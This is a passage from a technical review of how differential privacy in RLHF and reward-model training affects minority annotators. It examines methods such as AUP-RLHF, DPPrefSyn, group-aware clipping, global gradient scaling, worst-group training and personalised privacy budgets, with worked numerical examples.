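With a smaller τ, more labels from each annotator can make it easier to exclude a minority. In the earlier example, 10% of annotators choose answer A with probability 0.9 and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.2. If every comparison offers the same kind of choice and the feature difference has length 1, the distance between two annotators' average gradients is the difference in how often they chose A. This distance is about 0.7 between the groups, and it doesn't shrink as the model learns.

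When each annotator provides 50 labels, one in the majority differs from the group's average by about 0.06. A τ of 0.25 would therefore cover nearly all pairs within a group, and since 2τ is only 0.5, the algorithm would remove the minority. With ten labels each, chance differences are more than twice as large. To cover the same share of pairs, τ would have to be about 0.55, and the minority would be within 2τ of most other annotators. Collecting more labels per person therefore makes dissenters easier to distinguish from chance variation and more likely to be treated as outliers.

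Removing the minority raises the predicted share who prefer B from 73% to 80%, and B's lead in reward from 0.99 to 1.39 points. The algorithm also removes all of a minority annotator's labels, including any that match everyone else's. But an annotator who disagrees with the majority on only a tenth of comparisons would differ from it by about 0.07 and would stay in the batch.

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on film reviews and Reddit summaries with two language models, and it generally outperformed the other annotator-level methods. With GPT-4 judging the summaries, the smaller model trained with AUP-RLHF beat the model it started from 63% of the time at ε = 8, but only 39% of the time at ε = 3, where every private method was below 50%. These win rates don't show how many annotators the algorithm removed or what those people preferred.

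### Learning several sets of preferences

A method designed for disagreement should be better for minority annotators. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) introduced DPPrefSyn, which learns several reward models and uses them to create artificial comparisons. Its privacy guarantee applies to a single record, including the prompt and both answers.

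DPPrefSyn turns each comparison into a list of numbers that describes how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one. It privately reduces this list from around a thousand numbers to 20 and groups similar comparisons into clusters, usually five. It then trains a linear reward model on each cluster with DP-SGD.

To create an artificial comparison, the method takes a public prompt and has a language model write five answers. The method then picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size. That cluster's reward model scores the five answers, and the highest-scoring becomes the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A cluster with 15% of the real comparisons therefore determines about 15% of the artificial ones.

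Before training the reward models, however, DPPrefSyn discards every cluster with fewer than |D|/(K + 4) comparisons, where |D| is the size of the dataset and K is the number of clusters. With five clusters, the cut-off is 11.1% of the dataset. This is close to the 11.3% for AUP-RLHF only by coincidence, because the cut-off depends on the number of clusters and would be 14.3% with three and 8.3% with eight.

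DPPrefSyn's minimum cluster size is far higher than the definition of differential privacy requires. In Anthropic's data, it is about 17,900 of the 160,800 comparisons. The noisy count described earlier can usually detect an unlisted category with only 20 members at ε = 1. DPPrefSyn needs larger clusters because it trains a reward model on each one, and a lower minimum would require more noise in that training for the same ε.

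Rare preferences may disappear even earlier, during the reduction to 20 numbers, which keeps the directions in which the comparisons vary most. A preference that affects few comparisons adds little variation, so the method may drop the features that express it.

The method also clusters comparisons rather than annotators. In the example with answers A and B, 27% of labels favour A, but two thirds of those labels come from the majority. If the method puts the comparisons that favour A in one cluster, that cluster easily passes the cut-off, even though the minority is only 10% of annotators. About 27% of the artificial comparisons would then favour answers like A. This preserves the disagreement in the data, but a chatbot trained on all these comparisons together will still favour B.

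Gao and Yang also trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the average of the clusters' reward models as the reward. If they weighted each model equally, small clusters that survived the cut-off would have more influence than their share of the comparisons. For example, a cluster with 12% of the comparisons would have 20% of the influence over the average.

Gao and Yang tested whether modelling diverse preferences helps by varying the number of clusters on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, at ε = 4. They measured performance as the share of prompts on which GPT-4o chose the chatbot's answer over the human-preferred answer in the test data. Performance improved from one cluster to three, then stayed about the same with five or eight. This suggests that several reward models produce better training data on average. It doesn't show that the chatbot serves people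 with unusual preferences any better, because a single judge, GPT-4o, scored every answer.

They also checked whether clusters match groups of annotators, using two simulated groups like those in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment. In one cluster, 93.1% of comparisons came from the group that wanted answers for schoolchildren, and in the other, 95.6% came from the group that wanted answers for PhD students. But this is weak evidence that the method would find a small group with a subtler difference, because the test used no privacy noise and the two groups had opposite tastes.

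At ε = 4 on OpenAssistant, DPPrefSyn achieved a win rate of 11.9%, compared with 6.1% for private training on the original comparisons. When Gao and Yang gave the second method answers from the language model that DPPrefSyn uses, its win rate rose to 9.5%. More than half of DPPrefSyn's advantage therefore came from better answers, not from a better model of people's preferences.

This reliance on generated answers can also limit what a minority gains. If the language model writes a minority's preferred kind of answer 5% of the time, such an answer appears among the five candidates for only 23% of prompts. For the other prompts, even a perfect reward model for that minority could only select from answers its members don't want.

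### Does stronger privacy preserve diverse answers?

One set of results seems to suggest that privacy can protect minority views. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) found that models trained with stronger privacy gave less concentrated answers to opinion questions, which they interpreted as better preservation of diversity.

Qi and colleagues' main experiment used 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and gender. They reworded each question 20 times and trained language models to predict the median response. The median removes most disagreement before privacy has any effect. If 60% of respondents choose 2 on a ten-point scale and 40% choose 9, the median is 2. The mean would be 4.8, which no respondent chose. The researchers also tried the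 mean and the most common response, but the median gave the lowest prediction error.

They compared three ways of adding privacy:

- **Randomised response** keeps the median with a known probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other responses, chosen at random.
- **The exponential mechanism** picks a response at random, giving much higher probability to more popular ones.
- **DP-SGD** leaves the responses unchanged and adds noise during training.

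The next table shows each method's lowest prediction error with one of the two models, as a fraction of the response scale. An error of 0.09 is about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Method | Lowest error | ε at that error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.092 | – |
| Randomised response | 0.089 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.129 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.145 | 513 |

Randomised response did best, but these budgets are too large to give much formal protection. The comparison also makes randomised response look better than it is, because Qi and colleagues seem to have randomised the label separately for each rewording of a question. That would make the total ε for a question up to 20 times the stated one. With four possible responses at ε = 1, each copy keeps the true median 47.5% of the time and changes to each alternative 17.5% of the time, so the true median would usually be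 the most common label among 20 copies.

The exponential mechanism serves annotators who disagree with the majority no better than the median does, because it is a noisy vote for the most popular response. Under Qi and colleagues' formula, each extra vote multiplies a response's probability by e^(ε/2). If 600 people choose one response and 400 choose another, the first wins practically every time at ε = 1.

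The results on diversity come from a different experiment, which used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of how people in different countries answered multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues trained the model on samples of these answers, so minority answers remained in the data. They then compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it.

| Training | Similarity to human answers | Probability on the wrong answers |
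|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.686 | 37.2% |
| Without privacy | 0.843 | 18.2% |
| Randomised response, ε = 10 | 0.846 | 17.8% |
| Randomised response, ε = 5 | 0.836 | 18.9% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 0.748 | 29.3% |

The last column is the total variation distance, the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other answers to match people's responses.

With large privacy budgets, the models exaggerated the most common view, giving their top answer an average probability of 0.75 when the target was 0.58. With strong privacy, the average fell below 0.51, so the models spread probability across the answers more evenly than the target did.

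But wider answers help a minority only if the extra probability goes to views that people hold. The next table shows what randomised response at ε = 1 does to an invented question with four options.

| Option | People who chose it | Expected share after random flips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 27% |
| C | 12% | 21% |
| D | 0% | 17% |

Option C, the minority view, gains nine points, but option D gains 17 even though no one chose it. A model trained on these labels would look more diverse only because some of its answers are random.

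Qi and colleagues' results support this explanation. If strong privacy had preserved people's real disagreements, the model's answers should have become more similar to theirs, but at ε = 1 they became less similar. Privacy also can't explain the tiny improvement at ε = 10, because randomised response with four options changes only about one label in 7,000 at that budget.

A developer could correct the labels on average, as Chowdhury and colleagues do for comparisons. In the invented example, this would return option D to zero and option C to 12%, apart from chance error. Common views are exaggerated without privacy, which is a problem for minorities, but flipping labels at random is a poor remedy. Qi and colleagues recommend that future work use the full distribution of responses instead of a single label.

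### What have researchers measured directly?

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data. Cho and Sun, Zhang and colleagues, and Gao and Yang report average performance, and Qi and colleagues compare models with whole populations. None of these five studies reports the accuracy of a private reward model for separate groups of annotators, so they don't directly measure how much privacy harms a dissenting group. Other researchers may have done so.

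The choice of data is part of the reason. Gao and Yang note that the datasets they used, including Anthropic's, contain no information about annotators' groups. PRISM and Community Alignment would be more suitable because both record who supplied each label.

A researcher could train a reward model on one of these datasets with and without privacy and compare how much accuracy drops for each group. If a group supplies 5% of the comparisons and the researcher sets aside a fifth of them for testing, there would be about 2,300 test comparisons in Community Alignment and 270 in PRISM. At an accuracy of around 65%, the standard error is about one percentage point in Community Alignment and three in PRISM. An eight-point drop from privacy would be obvious in Community Alignment but less certain in PRISM.

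Testing on pairs where the groups disagree would be more informative but needs more data. If the minority group differs from the majority on a tenth of its comparisons, even Community Alignment would have only about 230 such comparisons to test. The deductions about AUP-RLHF and DPPrefSyn would be easier to check. A researcher could run either method on the same data and count how many of each group's labels it removes.

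## What can reweighting and group-aware clipping recover?

Reweighting and group-aware clipping can recover much of the accuracy a group loses because clipping shortens its gradients or because larger groups outweigh it. In one experiment, group-aware clipping cut a rare class's accuracy loss from 68 points to 4. These methods cannot recover a preference that the noise has hidden, and most of them require the developer to know who belongs to which group.

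### A weight of nine, before and after clipping

Without differential privacy, a developer can make up for a group's small size by giving its examples more weight. If 90 annotators prefer answer A to answer B and 10 prefer B, a weight of 9 on each of the 10 gives the two sides equal total weight. The model then predicts an even split instead of 90% for A.

With DP-SGD, the developer can apply the weight before or after clipping. Suppose again that a gradient's length equals the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, and let C = 1. A weight applied before clipping makes each dissenter's gradient nine times as long, but clipping then cuts it to 1. The ten dissenters' gradients therefore add up to 10. The majority's gradients balance them when the model gives B a probability of 11.1%, because 90 × 0.111 is about 10. The weight of 9 lowers the prediction for A only from 90% to 89%.

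Applying the weight after clipping produces the even split. But each dissenter can then change the sum by up to 9, so hiding her contribution takes nine times as much noise. The table uses a noise multiplier of 0.8 and shows the largest pull each side can have.

| Weight on dissenters | Noise | Dissenters' pull | Others' pull | Dissenters relative to noise | Others relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
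| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 90 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 9, after clipping | 7.2 | 90 | 90 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The dissenters' signal is no stronger relative to the noise than before, while the majority's is one-ninth as strong. Giving the majority a weight of 1/9 has the same effect, except that the steps differ in length. Copying each dissenter's record nine times doesn't help either, because the nine clipped copies can still add up to 9.

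The developer could instead leave the noise at 0.8 and accept a weaker guarantee for the dissenters. In a noisy count with ε = 1, a vote that counts nine times has ε = 9. That vote can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 8,100, compared with 2.7 for a vote that counts once.

Xu and colleagues tested weights applied after clipping, with enough extra noise to protect everyone. In an experiment on handwritten digits, each 8 had a weight of about 11 and each 2 a weight of about 0.9. Both digits lost 15 points of accuracy compared with the non-private model, whereas under ordinary DP-SGD the 2s had lost 7 points and the 8s had lost 68. The weights didn't strengthen the signal from the 8s relative to the noise, so much of the 8s' original loss probably came from being outweighed by the other digits.

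Equal losses can therefore mean that everyone loses a lot. Weights based on group size can also overcorrect. Xu and colleagues sampled 30,000 men and 10,000 women from the Dutch census records. With DP-SGD, the women lost 24 points and the men lost 9. With weights, the women gained 3 points over the non-private model and the men lost 14.

### A clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues' own method, DPSGD-F, gives each group its own clipping bound. Each training step works as follows:

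1. Count how many gradients in each group are longer than a base bound $C_0$ and how many are not, and add noise to the counts.
2. Give group k the bound
$$C^k=C_0\left(1+\frac{m^k/b^k}{m/b}\right),$$
where $m^k/b^k$ is the share of the group's gradients that exceed $C_0$, and $m/b$ is the share in the whole batch.
3. Clip each gradient to its group's bound, add noise in proportion to the largest bound, and update the model.

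Suppose $C_0$ = 1 and half of all gradients exceed it. If all the 8s' gradients exceed it, the bound for the 8s is 3. If a quarter of the 2s' gradients exceed it, the bound for the 2s is 1.5. The noise must be large enough to hide a contribution of length 3, so everyone keeps at least the stated guarantee, and the 2s get a stronger one because their contributions have length at most 1.5.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each group lost compared with non-private training.

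| Data | Group | DP-SGD | Weights after clipping | Group-specific bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2s | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| | 8s | 68 | 15 | 4 |
| Dutch, equal groups | Men | 15 | 16 | 2 |
| | Women | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Dutch, 25% women | Men | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| | Women | 24 | gain of 3 | 4 |

The clipping bounds depend on the gradients rather than group size, so they also helped the men in the Dutch data, where the groups were equal in size but the men's gradients were long for other reasons.

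Part of this improvement comes from less clipping. The largest bound in the digit experiment was close to 3, and Xu and colleagues also ran ordinary DP-SGD with a bound of 3 for everyone. The 8s then lost 20 points instead of 68. The higher bound therefore accounts for the fall from 68 points to 20, and separate bounds for the fall from 20 to 4. A higher bound also lengthens every step if the learning rate stays the same, which matters because the model with a bound of 1 was far from fully trained.

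The published settings add noise with a standard deviation of 8 to each count, yet an average batch contains only 2.3 images of the digit 8. Estimates of how many of these images exceed $C_0$ should be almost useless in a single step, and the paper doesn't explain why the bounds still worked so well. When Esipova and colleagues repeated the comparison, the 8s still lost 25 points with group-specific bounds.

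For annotators, separate bounds are sometimes no better than one higher bound. In the earlier example with C = 0.3, a bound of 0.9 for the ten dissenters alone would correct the distorted prediction. But a bound of 0.9 for everyone needs the same noise and has the same effect, because the majority's gradients are only 0.1 long. Separate bounds produce a different model from one higher bound only when the majority's gradients are long enough for the lower bound to shorten them.

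### Scaling all gradients by the same factor

Esipova and colleagues designed their method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, to stop clipping from turning the average gradient away from some groups. It multiplies all gradients by the same number wherever possible:

1. Choose a limit Z that should be longer than nearly every gradient.
2. Multiply each gradient no longer than Z by $C_0/Z$, and clip any longer one to length $C_0$.
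3. Add the usual noise for a bound of $C_0$ and update the model.
4. Make a noisy count of the gradients that are close to Z or longer. Raise Z if there are many and lower it if there are few.

In the earlier dataset, nine examples have the gradient (3, 0) and one has (0, 12). With Z = 12 and $C_0$ = 1, these gradients become (0.25, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.225, 0.1), which points the same way as the original average of (2.7, 1.2). Ordinary clipping gave an average of (0.9, 0.1), which points in a different direction.

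The method doesn't use group labels, unlike the methods from Xu and colleagues and from Tran and colleagues. This is a considerable advantage for annotators, because a company may not be allowed to collect labels such as religion, storing them creates a new privacy risk, and a rare preference may not correspond to any label.

Esipova and colleagues compared the methods on the digits at ε = 5.9 and on classifying celebrity photographs by gender at ε = 2.5. An older version of global scaling discards gradients longer than Z instead of clipping them.

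| Training | 2s | 8s | Celebrities without glasses | Celebrities with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Group-specific bounds | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| Global scaling, older version | 90.6% | 62.0% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Global-Adapt recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that privacy had taken away for both the 8s and the people with glasses. It was also the most accurate private method for the larger groups, so it didn't help the smaller groups by hurting the larger ones.

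However, global scaling is less different from ordinary DP-SGD than it seems. The noisy sum in step 3 equals

$$\frac{C_0}{Z}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{Z}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2Z^2I)\right).$$

This is DP-SGD with a clipping bound of Z and a learning rate multiplied by $C_0/Z$. The method's contribution is to choose a high bound automatically and shorten the steps to match. As with any higher bound, this restores the balance between groups but doesn't strengthen the small group's signal relative to the noise.

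The automatic choice of Z can also fail to account for a very small group. Z stops changing when the share of gradients above the threshold in step 4 reaches a level that the developer sets. If that level is 10% and the threshold is Z, 10% of gradients remain longer than Z, and these could include every gradient from a group that supplies 1% of the data.

### Does global scaling survive a retest?

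Esipova and colleagues used a single combination of training settings for each dataset. Demelius and colleagues tested Global-Adapt on their six datasets with the same wide range of settings they had used for DP-SGD.

In most settings, Global-Adapt did better than DP-SGD on the Adult, employment and celebrity data. On the re-arrest data, it mostly made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. On the digit data, accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, but the accuracy gap between digits occasionally widened. With settings carried over from the non-private model, Global-Adapt significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on the Adult and celebrity data, but after tuning, it did so on the celebrity and digit data.

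Demelius and colleagues conclude that the method isn't a robust solution but is a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD because it seldom does harm. That conclusion fairly summarizes the results on all six datasets, but it understates the benefit for small groups, since tuning ordinary DP-SGD had failed to narrow the gap on the celebrity and digit datasets. The equivalence with a higher clipping bound may explain some of the mixed results, since a developer can get part of the same benefit by tuning the bound of DP-SGD. Demelius and colleagues tried no bound above 1, so they may have missed the settings in which ordinary DP-SGD comes closest to the method.

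### Fairness constraints

Tran and colleagues add fairness constraints to the training objective to reduce the gap between each group's excess loss and the whole population's. The constraints target the clipping and noise terms in a group's excess loss.

The noise term is easiest to see in a simpler private method, which trains a model normally and adds noise once to the finished parameters. If the noise on each parameter has standard deviation s, the gap for group a is approximately

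$$\frac{s^2}{2}\,\big|\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)-\mathrm{Tr}(H)\big|,$$

where Tr(H) is the total curvature of the loss for the whole population. For a linear model with squared error, this curvature is proportional to the average squared length of the feature vectors. If one group's average is 4 and another's is 1, noise costs the first group four times as much. Tran and colleagues show that rescaling each group's features to the same average length removes the difference, but the system then has to know a person's group whenever it makes a prediction. A reward model could avoid this by rescaling every comparison to the same length, although it would lose whatever information the lengths carried.

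A model can satisfy a constraint on the gap between groups by doing worse for the group that was ahead. The weights that lowered the scores on both digits by 15 points have the same weakness. Tran and colleagues tested their constraint method on several datasets, but Esipova and colleagues compared it with their own only on the two sets of census records, because its published code handled only two-way classification and was too slow for images. On the Dutch records, the constraints made the women's gradients much longer than they were under DP-SGD, so the method may have moved part of the problem from one group to the other.

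*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) gives theoretical bounds on the error of a private classifier with a fairness constraint when several institutions hold the data. The analysis needs a special measure of error because a classifier that violates the constraint can be more accurate than the best one that obeys it.

### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of equalising losses, a developer can minimise the loss of whichever group is worst off. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, began the formal study of this goal under differential privacy. With p groups and $L_i(w)$ as the expected loss of group i under parameters w, the aim is

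$$\min_w\;\max_{i\le p}\;L_i(w).$$

One of their algorithms starts with equal weights on all groups and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random according to the weights, draw a batch from it, and take a noisy gradient step.
2. Measure the current loss of every group and add noise to the results.
3. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its noisy loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

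For example, two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. If the exponent is half the loss, their weights become 55% and 45%.

The weights here make the algorithm draw from a group more often, which uses more of the privacy budget even though no one's gradient gets longer. In the extreme case, the algorithm would draw every batch from one of the p groups, and each of that group's records would appear p times as often as in pooled training. The noise in everyone's training would therefore be p times as large, or ten times as large with ten groups.

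Zhou and Bassily prove that, with K records in total and d parameters, a more refined algorithm comes within a distance of order

$$\sqrt{\frac pK}+\frac{p\sqrt d}{K\varepsilon}$$

of the best possible loss for the worst-off group, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. No private method can do much better when each group has a fixed dataset of K/p records. The table shows how the terms grow for 100,000 records and 100 parameters. They omit constants, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

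| Groups | Records per group | Sampling term | Privacy term, ε = 1 | Privacy term, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The two terms are equal when each group has d/ε² records. The privacy term is therefore minor for groups well above that size and dominant for groups well below it. That size is 100 times as large at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1.

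Zhou and Bassily have another algorithm for developers who can keep collecting data from any group. It does better with many groups because its privacy term grows with $\sqrt p$ instead of p. In practice, using it would mean recruiting more annotators from whichever group the model serves worst.

These results require a convex loss and the same number of records in every group, and they guarantee privacy only at the record level. If the groups were unequal, the smallest group would probably determine the error.

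Worst-group training also has a problem specific to preference data. If one group of annotators clicks at random, no model can bring the average loss on that group's labels below ln 2, or 0.69. The loss for a minority that chooses consistently 90% of the time can be as low as 0.33. The algorithm would therefore keep shifting weight away from the minority and toward the random group, even though the model can learn nothing from that group's labels.

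### A separate reward model for each group

All these methods still fit one model, so they can't satisfy two groups that want opposite answers to the same prompt. Separate reward models for each group can satisfy both, and they don't have to split the privacy budget because each annotator's labels enter only one model. But each model is trained on fewer people, which makes it harder to hide any one of them. In the central model of differential privacy, the privacy error under Chowdhury and colleagues' formula is ten times as large for a group that supplies a tenth of the labels.

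Whether separation helps therefore depends on how often the groups disagree. Suppose a company asks 90 majority and 10 minority annotators many questions and settles each one with a noisy count. Each group is unanimous on every question. The table shows how often the result goes against the minority.

| ε per question | Pooled, groups agree | Pooled, groups disagree | Separate count for the minority |
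|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 99% | 30% |
| 1 | almost never | almost always | 0.3% |

At ε = 0.1, a separate count serves the minority better than pooling only if the minority disagrees with the majority on more than about 30% of questions. At ε = 1, disagreement on 0.3% of questions is enough. Strong privacy thus makes pooling more attractive, even for a minority that the majority sometimes outvotes.

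Max-min training, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues described earlier, fits a reward model for each group and trains the chatbot for the group with the lowest reward. It therefore depends on that group's reward model, which may be the one with the fewest labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the experiment on film reviews with smaller minorities. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell, and it needed about 20% of the data to do roughly as well as the majority. The experiment used no privacy noise, so scarce data alone caused the decline.

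### Sharing features between groups

Mukherjee and colleagues propose a compromise between one reward model and many. All groups share a matrix B that turns an answer's d features into a few broader traits, K in number. Each group then has its own weights for these traits. The reward parameters of group u are

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u ,$$

where $w_u$ contains K non-negative weights that add up to 1. With 1,000 features and 16 traits, a small group has to determine only 15 free numbers from its own labels instead of 1,000. The rest comes from everyone's data.

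They tested this with simulated groups. On film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. On school mathematics problems, the majority's score was based mostly on brevity and partly on correctness, and the minority's mostly on guiding questions and partly on correctness. The table gives the minority's average score. A chatbot trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

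| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped on reviews at every minority proportion tested, and on mathematics when the minority supplied 10% or less of the data. When the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the mathematics data, separate models did better. This makes sense if a larger group has enough data of its own and sharing mainly restricts its model. But separate models also scored much worse at 5% than at 1%, which more data shouldn't cause, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

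Both tasks were designed so that the two groups shared a trait. A trait that only the minority cares about, such as guiding questions, can enter B only through the minority's own labels. Mukherjee and colleagues' theory is too optimistic about this, because its error bound for each group depends only on the size of the whole dataset. If a group had no labels, nothing would determine its weights.

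In principle, shared traits should suit private training because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so noise on 16 weights is about eight times shorter than noise on 1,000. But the company would also have to learn B privately, and a trait that few annotators care about would be the first lost in that noise. Each annotator's labels would help determine both B and the weights, so the privacy budget would have to cover both.

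### Which methods have researchers tested with privacy?

The methods tested with privacy are mostly for classifiers, and those designed for groups of annotators mostly lack privacy.

| Method | Needs group labels? | Evidence with privacy | Evidence on reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after clipping | Yes | Classifiers | None |
| Group-specific bounds | Yes | Classifiers | None |
| Global scaling | No | Classifiers, with a mixed retest | None |
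| Tran and colleagues' constraints | Yes | Classifiers | None |
| Worst-group training | Yes | Proofs only | None |
| Separate reward models with max-min training | Yes, or a way to find groups | None | Simulated groups |
| Shared traits | Yes, or a way to find groups | None | Simulated groups |

The table's entries refer to the studies discussed here. Gao and Yang's DPPrefSyn, which uses a private reward model for each cluster, comes closest to filling the gap. Global scaling would be the easiest method in the table to try on a private reward model, since it changes only the training step and needs no information about the annotators.

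### What weights cannot restore

Weighting labels after noise has been added enlarges the noise along with the signal. Suppose 20 annotators all prefer answer A, and randomised response protects each label at ε = 0.1 by sometimes flipping it. On average, A then leads by one vote, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a majority vote picks B about 41% of the time. Giving these labels a weight of 9 raises the expected lead to nine votes and the standard deviation to about 40, so the vote is wrong just as often.

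A company that holds the true labels and adds noise once to the count would be wrong 18% of the time. This is the lowest error that differential privacy allows for a group of this size at ε = 0.1, so no choice of weights, clipping bounds or constraints can achieve a lower one. The company can reduce the error further only by finding more people who share the preference or by using a larger ε for these annotators.

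## Can minority annotators be given a larger privacy budget?

A company can give minority annotators a larger privacy budget than everyone else. When researchers gave a larger budget to one class of images at a time, accuracy on that class rose by 7 to 20 points. But a larger budget weakens privacy for the group's members. The company also has to know who they are, and other people have a reason to pretend to belong. Recruiting more annotators from the group avoids much of this, but it costs more and may be impossible if the group is very small.

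### Budgets that differ between people

Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015), in *Conservative or liberal?*, argued that a single privacy budget protects some people too little and others more than they want. They proposed personalised differential privacy, which gives each person a separate budget. When two datasets differ only in one person's data, that person's budget replaces the shared ε in the usual definition.

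*Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to give people different privacy budgets in DP-SGD. The Sample method draws people with larger budgets into batches more often. The Scale method draws everyone equally often but clips gradients less for people with larger budgets. The noise is the same for the whole batch, so it hides longer gradients less well.

They tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, 34% of the images had ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3.

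| ε | Chance of entering a batch (Sample) | Clipping bound (Scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.57 |

An image with ε = 3 could therefore influence the model about two and a half times as much as one with ε = 1. Ordinary DP-SGD has to apply the strictest budget, ε = 1, to everyone, and it reached 52.8% accuracy. Both new methods reached 54.9% with the same training settings and about 58% with separately tuned settings.

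Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, argue that this kind of comparison is too easy because a company could also drop the people with the strictest budgets and use a higher ε for the rest. For estimating an average with two budget levels, they prove that personal budgets reduce the mean squared error at most fourfold compared with the better of two simple options: using everyone's data at the lower ε, or using only the less strict people's data at the higher one. They expect similar results for other tasks but haven't proved them.

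### One group with a larger budget

Boenisch and colleagues assigned those budgets at random, so the results don't show what happens to a particular group. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, they gave one class a different budget and left the other nine at ε = 2. They repeated this for each of the ten classes, and the table shows the average results.

| Budget of the chosen class | Accuracy on that class | Accuracy on the other nine |
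|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| ε = 2 | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| ε = 3 | 66.6% | 53.0% |

Raising a class's budget from 2 to 3 improved its accuracy by 12 points on average and lowered accuracy in the other classes by about two points each. Average accuracy over all ten classes fell slightly, from 54.8% to 54.3%, even though the researchers had weakened privacy for a tenth of the images and strengthened it for none.

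The larger budget thus seems to have worked mainly by shifting influence from one class to another. If training samples one class more often, or clips its gradients less, the model will also predict that class more often. It will then label more of that class's images correctly, even if it has become no better at telling the classes apart. For annotators who disagree with the majority, a larger budget would similarly work in part by giving their preferences more weight.

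All ten classes had the same number of images, so the experiment doesn't test whether a larger budget can make up for a group's small size. A test on handwritten digits doesn't either. In that test, Boenisch and colleagues adjusted each digit's budget by hand until the model was about equally accurate on all ten. Using budgets from ε = 0.5 for the digit 1 to 6.1 for the digit 9, instead of 3 for all, reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst digits from 2.0 points to 0.4. The right budget therefore depends on how hard a group is to learn as well as on its size.

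### How large would the budget have to be?

Suppose a company wants to publish the share of each group that prefers answer A. In a group of n people, one person can change the share by 1/n, so with a privacy budget of ε the noise has an average size of 1/(nε). For a group of 9,000 at ε = 0.5, that is 1/4,500. To have the same amount of noise, a group of 1,000 would need ε = 4.5, and a group of 100 would need ε = 45.

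The table gives the noise for a single question and for 100 questions that share the budget equally. The last column shows the ordinary sampling error when a group is evenly split. All errors are in percentage points.

| Group | ε | Noise, one question | Noise, 100 questions | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 people | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 people | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 people | 4.5 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

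The larger budget helps little with one question, because the noise was already much smaller than the sampling error. With 100 questions, it makes an otherwise useless result usable. A reward model with many parameters is more like the 100-question case. But the larger budget does not reduce sampling error, which remains three times as large for the minority as for the majority.

Randomised response allows a smaller increase because its error falls with the square root of n. If each group is evenly split, the 1,000 people match the majority's total error at ε = 1.9. But a group of fewer than about 540 people can't match it at any budget, since its sampling error alone is larger.

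These calculations treat the groups separately. When a company pools everyone into one average, an annotator with nine times the privacy budget can be given nine times the weight without adding noise. If the company gives the 1,000 minority annotators that full weight, together they count as much as the other 9,000.

A company that only wants an accurate overall average wouldn't do this. Under Cyffers and Ziani's formula, the best weight for a person with the larger budget, relative to one with the smaller budget, is at most

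$$1+\frac{8}{n_1\varepsilon_1^2},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of people with the smaller budget $\varepsilon_1$. With 9,000 people at ε = 0.5, this is 1.004. The noise is already small, and unequal weights would increase the sampling error. The formula assumes that everyone's data follow the same pattern, so it sees no benefit in hearing more from a minority. The minority would give up a great deal of privacy and gain almost no influence. A larger budget helps them only if the company also decides to give their views more weight or fits a separate model to their labels.

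### Weaker privacy for people who may be easier to identify

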